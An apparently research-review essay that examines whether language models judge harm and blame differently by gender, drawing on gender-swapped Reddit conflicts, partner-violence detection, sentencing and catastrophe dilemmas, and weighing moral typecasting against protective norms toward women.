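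The researcher should first check the descriptions by asking the model, in separate chats, how much praise or blame each person deserves and how powerful each one is. If the model rates chief executives as greedy, that job is not a neutral sign of power, and the story should use a different job, such as ship's captain.

Each accident story would then have the three versions described above: one loose, one that states the physical injury, and one that also states the pain. The model would answer a countable question about pain, a severity question and a sympathy question, each in its own chat. With 50 accidents and four phrasings of each question, this comes to 12 × 3 × 3 × 50 × 4 = 21,600 short chats. The explanations' predictions differ most clearly on the pain question when the physical injury is the same.

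| Explanation | Benefactor | Cruel person | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral typecasting | Less pain | Less pain | No difference |
| Liking and disliking | More pain or no difference | Less pain | Depends on the model's view of executives |
| Dehumanization of wrongdoers | No difference | Less pain | No difference |
| Belief that powerful people are tough | No difference | No difference | Less pain |

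The predictions compare each person with a bookkeeper who has no particular moral record, and more than one explanation may be true. If a model estimates the same pain for everyone but shows less sympathy for the chief executive, the cause is more likely to be less weight given to the executive's pain, or a general coolness toward executives, than an assumption that executives feel less pain.

The design also tests whether typecasting explains a gender gap in pain estimates. If a model estimates that men feel less pain because it treats them as moral agents, the gap should shrink when the story gives the man and the woman the same strong moral record. If the gap is just as large when both are benefactors as when both are bookkeepers, it probably has another cause, such as something the model learned about male and female bodies.

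## Personal conflicts retold with the genders swapped

No study appears to have varied a victim's moral record, power and gender separately. The closest, by Sharma and colleagues, varies only gender. They took 11,270 real quarrels from AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved wrongly, and retold each one with every combination of men and women. They then asked four language models whether the narrator was at fault, how much harm the other person had suffered and how much control that person had. A test of typecasting needs both harm and control ratings for the same person, and few studies of models include both.

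### Four versions of each quarrel

Each post has a narrator, who tells the story and asks for a verdict, and one other person in the conflict. Sharma and colleagues kept only posts that stated both genders and on which at least 70% of the forum's votes agreed. OpenAI's GPT-4o then produced the versions with two men, two women, a male narrator and a woman, or a female narrator and a man. In one post, a male narrator's boyfriend keeps dropping used contact lenses around the home, so the narrator picks up the dried lenses and drops them on him. In the other versions, the boyfriend becomes a girlfriend, the narrator becomes a woman, or both.

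The models were GPT-5 mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-32B and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen. Each read one version at a time and classified the narrator as either at fault (alone or along with everyone else) or not at fault.

This design separates two effects that a simple comparison of men and women would mix together. Changing only the narrator's gender tests whether the model is more lenient toward a woman when it is judging her conduct. Changing only the other party's gender tests whether the model judges the same conduct more harshly when it affects a woman.

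### Who gets the blame

All four models favoured women in both roles.

| Model | Verdicts that blame the narrator | Narrator is a woman: change in blame (percentage points) | Narrator is a woman: odds of blame multiplied by | Other party is a woman: change in blame (percentage points) | Other party is a woman: odds of blame multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 4% | −0.9 | 0.74 | +2.6 | 3.5 |
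| Llama-70B | 8% | −1.0 | 0.48 | +3.8 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 18% | −1.6 | 0.65 | +8.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 25% | −1.1 | 0.91 | +9.4 | 2.7 |

The models' verdicts on the narrator depended much more on the other party's gender than on the narrator's own. Making the narrator a woman lowered the narrator's odds of being blamed by 9% to 52%, while making the other party a woman multiplied them by 2.7 to 9.2.

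The odds ratios make the effect look much larger than the percentage points do. With a male narrator, GPT-5 mini assigned blame in 14% of posts when the other party was a man and 23% when the other party was a woman. The odds are 0.14/0.86 ≈ 0.16 and 0.23/0.77 ≈ 0.30, so across the whole collection they were about 1.8 times as high with a woman. The odds ratio of 9.2 comes from a regression that gives every post its own baseline, so it describes the change within a single post. That change makes no practical difference for most posts, but it matters in borderline quarrels. In the regression, a typical post with two men has about a 0.006% chance of a guilty verdict from GPT-5 mini, and making the other party a woman raises it to about 0.05%.

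GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict in 88% of the 22,532 comparisons that changed only the other party's gender. Replacing a man with a woman changed the verdict against the narrator 2,263 times and in the narrator's favour 447 times. Some of these changes are noise, which should go in both directions about equally often, so the difference of 1,816 is a better measure of the gender effect than the total number of changes.

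The models were lenient, and the forum had blamed the narrator in many of the posts on which their verdicts changed. It had done so in 44% of the posts where Llama blamed the narrator only when the other party was female, compared with 17% of the posts where Llama's verdict never changed. In some of the cases where the verdict changed, Llama may have been right about the woman's complaint and wrong to dismiss the man's. However, forum users judged only the original posts, so the study can't show whether models favour women more than people do.

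Earlier studies had found the same direction of bias. In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) found that models judging relationship conflicts favoured women most, then people with gender-neutral names, then men. For *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements*, Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024) gave models paired stories with male and female characters. Sharma and colleagues cite it among the studies in which swapping genders changed verdicts, and they extended this work by varying the gender of each of the two roles independently.

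### How the models rated the other person

For 15% of the posts, the models rated the other party from 1 to 10 on seven questions. The table shows how the average rating changed when that person was a woman instead of a man, across the four models and both narrator genders. The last column gives how often a larger change in the rating coincided with a verdict that turned against the narrator.

| Rating of the other party | Change when she is a woman | Significant predictor of a changed verdict (out of 8 tests) |
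|---|---|---|
| Harm or distress suffered | +0.29 to +0.47 | 6 |
| Sympathy | +0.42 to +0.50 | 6 |
| Reasonableness of her actions | +0.29 to +0.49 | 6 |
| Vulnerability | +0.30 to +0.61 | 5 |
| Need for protection | +0.31 to +0.52 | 4 |
| Responsibility for the conflict | −0.55 to −0.34 | 5 |
| Agency (control over the situation) | −0.22 to −0.15 | 4 |

The changes are modest. An average rise of 0.3 to 0.5 would result if a third to a half of the posts moved up by one point and the rest stayed the same. But every model's ratings changed in the same direction on all seven questions.

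The harm ratings also rose by 0.27 to 0.44 points in posts where the model cleared the narrator in both versions, so the increase does not come only from deciding that the narrator did wrong. Blame could still explain part of it, since a model might blame a narrator somewhat more without changing its two-way verdict.

Sharma and colleagues tested how the ratings relate to verdicts by comparing posts in which the verdict turned against the narrator with posts in which it stayed favourable. Where the association was significant, each additional standard deviation of increase in perceived harm multiplied the odds of a changed verdict by 1.22 to 1.37. For GPT-5 mini and male narrators, the verdict changed in 178 of 1,446 posts (12%), and one additional standard deviation would bring that to about 16%. Sympathy and reasonableness predicted changed verdicts slightly better than harm did. For DeepSeek,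 none of the seven ratings predicted a changed verdict when the narrator was a man, although its harm ratings for women also rose.

These numbers can't show that perceived harm causes blame, because they would also fit if the blame came first. Mediation analysis has the same limit. The researchers also tested each rating in a separate regression, and the ratings probably rise and fall together, so perceived harm may predict verdicts only because posts with more of it also evoke more sympathy. If perceived harm does cause the verdicts, the gender gap in blame should shrink when the post makes clear how much harm was done, for example by adding that the other party laughed about the quarrel an hour later.

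### Typecasting or a preference for women

The ratings fit typecasting in one important respect. Models rated women as more harmed and as having less agency and responsibility, as expected if they treat women more as moral patients. Typecasting would also explain both blame results. A female narrator would get less blame because she seems less of an agent, and conduct that affects a woman would get more blame because she seems more of a patient. A simple halo effect, in which a model rates women higher on everything desirable, doesn't fit as well, because control over a situation is usually desirable and the models attributed less of it to women.

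Sharma and colleagues instead favour the women-are-wonderful effect, people's tendency to evaluate women more favourably than men on social and moral qualities. The preference is for warmth and kindness rather than power, so it can coexist with a belief that men are more competent and dominant. It overlaps with benevolent sexism, a set of protective attitudes that idealise women and treat them as dependent on care. A model that had absorbed these attitudes would rate women as kinder, more vulnerable and less in control, even without any trade-off between agency and suffering.

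The reasonableness ratings support this explanation over typecasting. Typecasting predicts that a moral patient gets less credit as well as less blame. The models gave women less responsibility for the conflict but rated their actions as more justified, and the change in the justification ratings was about as large as the change in harm ratings. A defender of typecasting could reply that calling someone's behaviour reasonable only means there is little to forgive.

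Another possibility is that models treat being harmed as a sign of good character. People show a "virtuous victim" effect, in which they see the victim of a wrong as more moral than someone who behaved identically but suffered no wrong. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, found a larger effect in five models than in people. If a model estimates more harm to the woman and gives her more moral credit for it, it could rate her as more reasonable without having a general preference for women. Her higher rating would still be a problem for typecasting.

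The agency question is also a poor measure of moral agency. It was about how much control the other party had over how the situation unfolded, which is closer to general agency. A woman might have less control over a dispute with a richer or stronger man but be just as capable of right and wrong. This rating also changed the least of the seven.

Even a better agency question would not be enough to show typecasting, which is a claim about how a judge sees one person. Two unrelated stereotypes, that women get hurt more easily and that women have less control, would produce the same averages. A more direct test would check whether perceived harm rises most in the posts where perceived agency falls most. These quarrels would suit this test, since the other party has often suffered something and partly caused it. In his account of dyadic morality, Varshney says that a judge can't settle on one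 view of such a person.

A third explanation is that a model may follow a protective norm, holding people to a stricter standard when their conduct affects a woman, much as moral chivalry makes people more reluctant to harm women. This would explain why, in the regressions, the effect of the other party's gender was roughly 3 to 11 times as large as the effect of the narrator's. A general preference for women would not easily explain that gap, because it should help them in both roles. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a backlash against women who assert their own interests may have weakened the effect of the narrator's gender.

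The difference may have a simpler explanation, though. The narrator has about 350 words to explain herself, while the other party appears only through her account. The model has to infer more about the other party, and stereotypes have more influence when there is less information.

Some of what the model fills in could be true. Men are stronger on average, so a man shouting at a woman may frighten her more than a woman shouting at a man would frighten him. The researchers told the models not to invent missing facts when rating the other party, but a model can follow that instruction and still interpret a shout differently depending on who is shouting at whom. If physical danger were the main reason for the effect, the effect should be unusually large in quarrels about safety. Sharma and colleagues found no significant increase in those quarrels for any of the four models, although only 437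 posts involved safety.

The effect of the other person being a woman was larger in quarrels about communication and relationships, and smaller in quarrels about family. In quarrels about housework, the effect was larger by 5 percentage points in GPT-5 mini and 7 in Qwen. Women do more housework than men in most couples, so a model may assume that a man who leaves the dishes for his girlfriend is adding to an unfair load. Even if that assumption is reasonable for the average couple, it could be unfair to a particular man.

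The team also had the models answer as people from 19 countries. For every country, GPT-5 mini, Llama and Qwen assigned more blame when the other party was female. Earlier research on people had found a smaller women-are-wonderful effect in countries with more gender equality, but the models showed no clear trend like this. Their preference might have a different source, or telling a model to answer as someone from a country might not make it judge as people there do.

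The study is good evidence that these models treat the same conduct as more harmful and more blameworthy when it affects a woman. It is weak evidence for typecasting, because protective and idealising attitudes toward women can account for all seven ratings, while typecasting does not easily explain the reasonableness ratings.

### What the rewriting changed besides gender

GPT-4o had instructions to make as few changes as possible, but it sometimes changed more than gender. In the post about contact lenses, it also made two trivial corrections, capitalizing an "i" and adding a missing "an". Any difference in tone between original and edited posts could bias the results if the originals had an uneven mix of genders. An uneven mix is likely in posts about romantic couples. Most couples are different-sex, so most of the same-sex versions would be edited ones.

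The rewriting rules created a larger problem for the narrator comparison. If the narrator had a spouse who wasn't the other party, changing the narrator's gender also changed the spouse's, and any pregnancy moved to whichever spouse was now the woman. In an example from the instructions, a man's sister tells his exhausted, pregnant wife to stop complaining. In the swapped version, the narrator is pregnant and exhausted, and her brother tells her to stop complaining. A model might sympathise more with her than with the male narrator because she is pregnant, rather than because she is a woman.

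Human annotators gave 100 of the rewrites an average of 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness. A human audit of 50 rewrites found that 92% of narrators and all of the other parties had the intended gender. If 8% of narrators had the wrong gender, the measured effect of the narrator's gender would be about 16% too small. An error of that size is far too small to explain why the narrator's gender had so much less effect than the other party's.

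Swaps that turn a different-sex couple into a same-sex one are a more serious concern, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were explicitly not about romance. A female other party still multiplied the odds of blame by 2.1 to 4.2 across all four models, and the effect of a female narrator remained significant in three. But Llama's odds ratio for the other party fell from 8.1 to 4.2, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 9.2 to at most 4.2, so romantic conflicts seem to account for a good deal of the original effect.

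Even in the full set of posts, a bias about different-sex couples could not explain the whole pattern. Replacing a boyfriend with a girlfriend creates a different-sex couple when the narrator is a man and a same-sex couple when the narrator is a woman. If models were simply harsher on narrators in different-sex couples, this change should raise blame for men and lower it for women. GPT-5 mini's blame rate rose for both, from 14% to 23% for men and from 13% to 21% for women.

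The choice of models limits how far the results generalise. Two of the four are related, since DeepSeek's model builds on Qwen, and none is close to the best models of late 2026. Other studies have tested newer models but focus mainly on the wrongdoer.

### Men and women who do the same wrong

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, asked ten models for advice on 1,298 situations in which the user has behaved badly. In one, the user keeps bees with a partner and has bought a stand with the money meant for the bees' winter sugar. The user asks whether this was reasonable and what the partner should do. The models wrote free-form answers, which a separate model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored for harshness toward the user, empathy, how serious they made the situation out to be (on a five-point scale) and whether they put all the blame on the user.

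About half the benchmark's design concerns couples, and the other half concerns public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. In the stories about couples, answers to men contained an average of 3.3 more punitive words than answers to women and had severity scores 0.40 points higher. Answers to men were also 23 percentage points more likely to assign full blame, while answers to women devoted 9 points more of their content to empathy. The models often explained a woman's misconduct as a symptom of insecurity or poor communication, which fits the part of typecasting in which someone who seems to be suffering seems less responsible.

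But the swap also changed the partner's gender. The man with the bees has a girlfriend and the woman has a boyfriend, so the gap could come from seeing men as worse offenders or from seeing women as more badly hurt. In the public conflicts, which stated only the user's gender, the severity gap nearly disappeared, averaging about 0.04 points, though answers to men were still 6 percentage points more likely to assign full blame.

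This difference suggests that the severity gap depended partly on the victim being female, which would agree with the large effect of the other party's gender in Sharma and colleagues' study. The difference could also come from a stereotype of controlling boyfriends that doesn't apply to a dispute at work. Stating the victim's gender in the public stories would help distinguish these explanations.

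Severity here measures how far an answer escalates the risk, as judged by another model, not how badly the victim is injured. The gap was largest for minor violence, at 0.49 points, which is consistent with a belief that men do more physical damage. But it was still 0.39 points for sabotaging a partner's career, where physical strength makes no difference.

The scoring seems reasonably sound. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.4 preserved the direction of 97.5% of the gaps. Three human annotators, who didn't know the user's gender, mostly agreed with the evaluator about which of two answers was more punitive or more blaming.

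Si and colleagues also compared versions of Qwen3 and found that instruction-tuned models were often more punitive toward men than the base model, so tuning seems to have strengthened the bias. But the base model's answers were less structured, and part of the increase may reflect a change in how the models write advice.

Another four-way swap casts doubt on whether models always treat women as more badly hurt than men. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) rewrote 475 Reddit posts in which the narrator describes being mistreated. They asked four models whether each post described abuse by a partner. The table shows how often two of the models answered yes, as a percentage of posts.

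| Narrator (victim) | Partner (wrongdoer) | Grok 3 | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Man | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| Man | Man | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| Woman | Woman | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| Man | Woman | 16.4% | 12.2% |

Both models recognised abuse less often when the wrongdoer was a woman. When the wrongdoer was a man, a female victim didn't increase recognition at all. Llama 4 showed yet another pattern, with more abuse recognised in same-sex couples than in different-sex ones. (Gemini 3's published figures are identical for two men and two women on all ten measures, which looks like a copying error, so it is best to leave them out.)

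These results don't directly contradict the higher harm ratings for women, because recognising abuse is different from rating harm. The victim also narrates these accounts. If a detailed first-person account leaves a model less to guess, that would explain why the victim's gender mattered so little.

Prama and colleagues also asked the models whether the wrongdoer intended to exert power and control. Grok, GPT and Llama were significantly less likely to answer yes when a woman mistreated a man than when the genders were swapped. This question bears on typecasting more directly than the abuse question, because intention is central to moral agency. But the study has no correct answers to compare the models' answers with, and coercive control may be more common among abusive men.

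AI systems are similarly lenient toward women when recommending prison sentences. *The effect of prompt framing on AI-generated sentencing recommendations* (2026) gave six systems the same case of aggravated assault in a domestic setting, once with a male offender and once with a female one. The systems consistently recommended shorter sentences for the woman and rated her as less of a threat to the community. The shorter sentences might therefore reflect a prediction that she was less likely to be dangerous in the future rather than a belief that she was less responsible.

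Bolzoni and Capraro report that in Lam and Mesch's *Virtual Judgments* (2026), several models recommended more lenient treatment for women who had committed violence against a partner, but not for women who had committed other offences. This suggests something specific to partner violence, such as an assumption that women's attacks do less damage or that the women were defending themselves. If models saw women in general as less capable of wrongdoing, they should have been more lenient about the other offences too.

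### Gray and Wegner's own stories

No study appears to have given a language model Gray and Wegner's own stories about the broken glass, the spilled coffee or the pain pills. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave GPT-3.5 fourteen of the 28 studies from Many Labs 2, the project that repeated the broken-glass experiment with people, but that experiment wasn't among the fourteen. The team may have left it out because the 2009 version showed pictures of the characters, and they excluded studies that used pictures, among others.

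For six of the fourteen studies, about a thousand runs produced the same answer every time or almost every time, which left nothing to analyse. A model asked whether Michael or Jeffrey felt more pain from the coffee might likewise choose "can't decide" in every run, so a replication would probably need more than copying the questionnaire into a chat. Even if the answer never varied, the probabilities the model assigned to each option could reveal a preference between the two men.

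The order of the options can also reverse a model's answer. GPT-3.5's self-description was politically conservative in 99.6% of runs, and liberal in 99.3% when Park and colleagues reversed the list. Newer models may be less sensitive to order, but a replication should still put Michael at each end of the scale in half the runs. It should also use new stories alongside the originals, since a model may have been trained on the 2009 paper and learned which answer its theory predicts.

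## Violence against a woman or a man to prevent a catastrophe

When models rated the retold quarrels, harm to women scored up to about half a point higher on a ten-point scale. Researchers have found much larger gender gaps by asking models whether it is acceptable to hurt a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear war. One model's answers differed by six points on a seven-point scale, the largest gap possible. Such answers might come from an assumption that men suffer less, but they might also come from a rule against hurting women.

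### GPT-4 and the nuclear apocalypse

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked GPT-4 whether it is OK to harass a woman, harass a man or sacrifice one person to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They asked each question 50 times, with answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-4 answered 1 every time for harassing a woman, but averaged 3.34 for harassing a man and 3.61 for sacrificing a person. It therefore rated harassing a woman as less acceptable than killing somebody.

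They then asked GPT-4 about abuse and torture, 20 times for each victim. It again gave abusing a woman a 1 whenever it answered, compared with an average of 4.2 for abusing a man. For torture, the averages were 4.25 for a woman and 4.74 for a man. The 95% confidence interval for the torture gap runs from about −0.3 to 1.2 points, so there may be a moderate gap, but it is much smaller than the 3.2-point gap for abuse.

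Fulgu and Capraro chose these two acts because abuse is central to public debate about violence against women and torture is not. They argue that if GPT-4 had learned a general protectiveness toward women from human writing, it would have objected more to both acts when the victim was a woman. They therefore suspect that the pattern comes from training on human feedback. They add that few people would rank the acts as GPT-4 did, citing a survey in which only 13% of respondents judged rape to be worse than homicide. That comparison is loose because the respondents were ranking crimes, not deciding what someone may do to prevent a disaster.

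In a more detailed story, a bomb disposal expert can disarm a nuclear bomb only with a code generated from the body of an innocent person under extreme stress. To get the code, the expert must kidnap that person and use physical violence. The expert is Andrew or Amanda, and the victim is Adam or Anna. The table shows GPT-4's average ratings of how acceptable the violence is. Two of the four figures are derived from the published regression results.

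| Expert | Victim is Adam | Victim is Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| Amanda | 6.40 | 3.10 |

The victim's gender made a larger difference when the expert was Amanda (3.30 points) than when it was Andrew (2.10 points), so an objection only to men attacking women can't explain GPT-4's ratings. Typecasting by gender could explain the whole table, because a model that treats men as agents might attribute more blame to Andrew and less suffering to Adam. A general preference for women would also explain it. People don't seem to judge male decision-makers more harshly, since Fulgu and Capraro cite an earlier experiment in which the decision-maker's gender had no effect on human judgments of such dilemmas.

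### Ten newer models

Bolzoni and Capraro put the same abuse and torture questions to ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. The table gives the average of up to 50 answers for each question.

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
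| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

No model rated violence against a woman as more acceptable than the same violence against a man. The ratings otherwise had little in common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully accepted three of the four acts and rejected abusing a woman. GPT-5.5 accepted both acts against a man and rejected both against a woman. Claude Fable 5's ratings stayed close to 5 ("somewhat agree") throughout. Mistral Small 4's averages were also near the middle of the scale, but its individual answers to three of the questions covered nearly the whole scale.

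The models refused to answer 24 times, always when the victim was a woman. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 times, all on the question about abuse, and Gemini refused eight times, five on abuse and three on torture. Counting each refusal as a rating of 1 raises Claude Fable 5's gap for abuse from 0.27 to about 1.5 points. A refusal may not mean strong disagreement, but the published average probably understates how differently this model treats female and male victims.

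### Other stakes, and no stake at all

Havinga asked six decision models similar questions. Decision models are language models built to choose among fixed options so that software can act on the answer. The six were Jev, from TypeSafe AI, and five open models. Havinga added insults and harassment to the list of acts and used five stakes: a nuclear apocalypse, a pandemic, a hostage crisis, a bomb and a kidnapped child. Each question had ten wordings.

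In all 120 combinations of six models, four acts and five stakes, the average rating was higher when the victim was a man, though in one case by only 0.03 points. When Havinga asked about the same acts with nothing at stake, most of the gaps nearly vanished.

| Act | Gap with a stake, averaged over the six models | Gap without a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 1.10 | 0.39 to 0.75 in four models |
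| Harass | 1.29 | −0.02 to 0.22 |
| Abuse | 0.77 | −0.02 to 0.22 |
| Torture | 0.82 | −0.02 to 0.22 |

These gaps come from average ratings. A model's top answers, its single most probable ratings, can exaggerate a difference between victims, as Jev's did for harassment. For harassment to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, Perplexity's pplx-decider had a gap of 2.76 points in its average ratings and 5.35 in its top answers. Top answers can also hide a difference. Suppose a model gives a rating of 2 a probability of 60% and a rating of 5 a probability of 40% for the woman, and 55% and 45% for the man. The averages are 3.2 and 3.35, but the top answer is 2 for both. In Havinga's test, the top answers showed a gap in only 85 of the 120 combinations, and never one that favoured the man.

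The average measures a model's leaning better than the top answer does, although the top answer is more useful for predicting what an application would do. Bolzoni and Capraro averaged over repeated chats, so their figures are more comparable to Havinga's averages than to the top answers.

Havinga also repeated the story about the bomb disposal expert. GPT-4 had rated Amanda's violence against Adam 4.65 points higher than Andrew's violence against Anna. In the six decision models, the difference was between 0.00 and 0.88. Reading probabilities instead of written answers doesn't explain the change, because the Qwen model underlying pplx-decider showed a difference of about 0.4 points with either method. The large difference on this story may therefore have been peculiar to GPT-4. Capraro told PsyPost that the 2024 paper does not claim that today's models behave in the same way (Dolan, 2026,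 *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases*).

### Whether models think men suffer less

Typecasting would explain these gaps if models treated men as moral agents and therefore as less sensitive to pain. In that case, torture should show at least as large a gap as abuse, since torture by definition inflicts severe suffering. The gap should also remain when no catastrophe is at stake, because a man's capacity for pain doesn't depend on whether there is a bomb to disarm.

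Bolzoni and Capraro's results seem to contradict the prediction about torture. Across their ten models, the mean gap was 2.13 points for abuse and only 0.78 for torture. GPT-5.5 accounts for more than half of the torture figure, so the torture gap was below the mean in most of the models.

However, Grok, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated torture close to 7 whether the victim was a woman or a man. When a model accepts torturing anyone to save the world, its ratings have little room left on the scale to reflect a judgement that a woman would suffer more. Without these three models and the three that gave a single answer throughout, the mean gap is 3.00 points for abuse and 1.87 for torture. The torture gap is still smaller, but the contrast is weaker and is based on only four models.

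Havinga's decision models don't show the contrast. The torture gap was at least as large as the abuse gap in four of the six, and the averages over all six were nearly the same (0.82 and 0.77). These models differ from Bolzoni and Capraro's in both training and answer format, so it is hard to tell why the results disagree. But the comparison of abuse with torture is a weak general argument against typecasting, because one of the two main studies doesn't reproduce the contrast.

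"Abuse" is also vague. A model may interpret "abuse a woman" as sexual or domestic violence and "abuse a man" as insults or rough handling. Its ratings would then compare two different acts, with the worse one done to the woman. This could produce a large gap for abuse even in a model that rates the same injury as equally painful for men and women. "Torture" is less ambiguous, so the gap would be smaller. Describing a specific act in the question, such as breaking somebody's finger, would avoid the problem.

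The gap nearly disappeared when nothing was at stake, which may be an effect of the scale rather than further evidence against typecasting. Harassing, abusing or torturing anyone is plainly wrong when there is nothing to gain, and a model that answers close to 1 for both victims can't show a gap, however it would rate their pain. Insults fit this explanation, since they are mild enough to be rated above the bottom of the scale and are the only act for which a clear gap remained.

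The size of the stakes gives a better reason to doubt that estimates of suffering drive the ratings. Suppose a model thinks torture hurts a woman twice as much as a man and accepts an act when

suffering prevented > suffering caused

A nuclear apocalypse would kill billions of people, so doubling one person's pain would barely change how that pain compares with the lives saved. A model that makes this comparison should accept torturing either victim, and the victim's gender should matter more when the stake is smaller, such as one kidnapped child. In Havinga's models, however, the harassment gap averaged 1.51 points under the apocalypse and 1.29 over all five stakes, so there is no sign that it shrinks as the stakes rise. Most of the gap probably doesn't come from weighing the victim's pain against the good the act would do. A model could still react more strongly to a woman's pain without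 weighing it against anything.

### A norm against violence toward women

The main rival explanation is that models follow a norm against violence toward women, which forbids the act regardless of how much it hurts. This would explain why GPT-4 gave harassing a woman the lowest possible rating all 50 times while its answers about killing a person varied. It would also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected abusing a woman but fully accepted torturing her. Capraro told Dolan that GPT-4 may be especially sensitive to kinds of harm that are "socially and politically salient".

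People have a norm that protects women from violence, though it is hard to separate from beliefs about vulnerability. *The Normative Protection of Women from Violence* (2000) examined 384 violent disputes and found that the police were more likely to hear of an attack on a woman if third parties saw it. *Taking sides*, a study of whom bystanders support in a dispute, found that differences in body size explain part of the effect of gender, but a strong effect remains.

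Hamby and Jackson, in *Size Does Matter*, asked 181 undergraduates to rate accounts of dating violence. The students saw a man's violence against a woman as more frightening, mainly because men are bigger and stronger. FeldmanHall and colleagues found a norm against harming women and a belief that women tolerate less pain. A model trained on human writing could easily have learned both the norm and the belief.

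Whether a broad or a narrow norm fits depends on the model. A narrow norm, which covers abuse because of its place in public debate, fits Claude Sonnet and Grok well. It doesn't fit GPT-5.5, whose gap was nearly as large for torture (4.22 points) as for abuse (5.06). GPT-5.5's answers suggest a broad norm against any violence toward women, but we would also expect them from a model that attributes less suffering to men.

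Chance could explain why Mistral Small 4 looks like a clearer exception. Only its torture gap was statistically significant, but its gaps for torture and abuse differed by 0.70 points with a standard error of about 0.5. Claude Fable 5's ratings show almost no sign of either norm, although its refusals to discuss abusing a woman could well come from one.

Havinga's results for insults are a more serious problem for this explanation. In most of the models, the gap was larger for insults, which are not violence, than for torture. Felson, in *When men fight with women (versus other men)*, found that men are less likely to threaten a woman with violence or attack her physically, but just as likely to attack her verbally. If the models had copied that norm, they should have shown little or no gap for insults.

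A belief that insults hurt women more than men would fit the result better. People in Reynolds and colleagues' research similarly expected an off-colour joke to cause a woman more pain. The result could also come from a wider norm of courtesy toward women, or from models interpreting "insult a woman" as a sexist insult. Asking how upset the person would be an hour later would help distinguish these explanations.

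A general preference for women probably explains only a small part of the gaps. Havinga also gave the models 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a kidney transplant. Five of the six models favoured women, but changing the person from a man to a woman raised the average probability of a "yes" by at most 1.5 percentage points. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but such a slight preference seems unlikely to produce gaps of one or two points on a seven-point scale.

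Some evidence also counts against Fulgu and Capraro's suspicion that human feedback created the gap. Havinga found the gap in all the underlying models he tested. One of these was Qwen3.5-4B-Base, whose name indicates that it learned to predict text but was not trained as a chatbot. In the apocalypse scenario, its gap was 0.46 points for both harassment and abuse, and 0.34 for torture.

This suggests that models learn some of the gap from human writing alone, and learn it almost equally for abuse and torture. Later training may enlarge it. Kev, a decision model made from this base model, had larger gaps for harassment (0.93) and torture (0.74), but not for abuse. The evidence is tentative because the base model was unreliable on other questions. In a test about who had written a child's sentence, changing the order of the options changed its top answer about a third of the time.

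### Acceptable harm and severe harm

None of these questions is about how much the victim suffers. A model's rating of whether an act is acceptable may depend on how much good the act would do, how much it would hurt the victim, how much the victim's pain matters, and whether a rule forbids the act. The victim's gender could affect any of the last three, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

GPT-4's acceptability ratings didn't follow severity even when the victims were all men. It rated abusing a man more acceptable than harassing one (4.2 compared with 3.34), although abuse is normally worse. GPT-5.5 rated abusing a man more acceptable than torturing him, but rated torturing a woman slightly more acceptable than abusing her. If acceptability ratings don't reliably fall as acts become more painful, a difference in acceptability is poor evidence of a difference in perceived pain.

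People can also accept harm to men more readily than harm to women without judging it to be milder. In *Worth the Risk?*, Graso, Reynolds and Aquino (2023) asked 160 Americans about a workplace programme that reduced reports of mistreatment by 36%. The programme also offended either male or female employees, depending on the version, and left them with psychological problems. Participants were more willing to accept the programme when it harmed men than when it harmed women (4.51 versus 3.94 on a seven-point scale). But they agreed about equally in both versions that it had a negative effect on those employees.

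This result has two weaknesses. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in perceived negative effect runs from about −0.5 to 0.6 points, so the data only narrowly rule out a difference as large as the one in acceptance. Participants also rated how much they agreed that there was a negative effect, and someone can agree strongly that an effect exists while thinking it small. The gap in acceptance came almost entirely from female participants, who rated the programme 4.64 when it harmed men and 3.10 when it harmed women. Male participants rated it 4.44 and 4.31. Even so, the study measured acceptability and harm separately in the same story, which the experiments on models have not done.

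Fulgu and Capraro came closest to asking a model about severity when they had GPT-4 rank moral violations. The list included sacrificing a person, as well as harassing, abusing and torturing a woman or a man. In 18 of 20 attempts, GPT-4 ranked sacrifice first because death is irreversible. Torture came next because of the severe pain, followed by abuse and then harassment. GPT-4 did not distinguish between male and female victims.

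So GPT-4 may have treated the harm as equal for both victims and still rated one act far less acceptable. But a list that names both genders makes the comparison obvious, and a model may answer that the two are equal because people expect that answer. When Havinga's models compared harassing a woman with harassing a man, four mostly answered that the two were equally wrong, but Cloudflare's clef-flash put 95% of its probability on harassing a woman being worse, and IBM's granite-switch put 66% on it. "Worse" is a moral verdict, so these answers don't show which victim the models would rate as suffering more.

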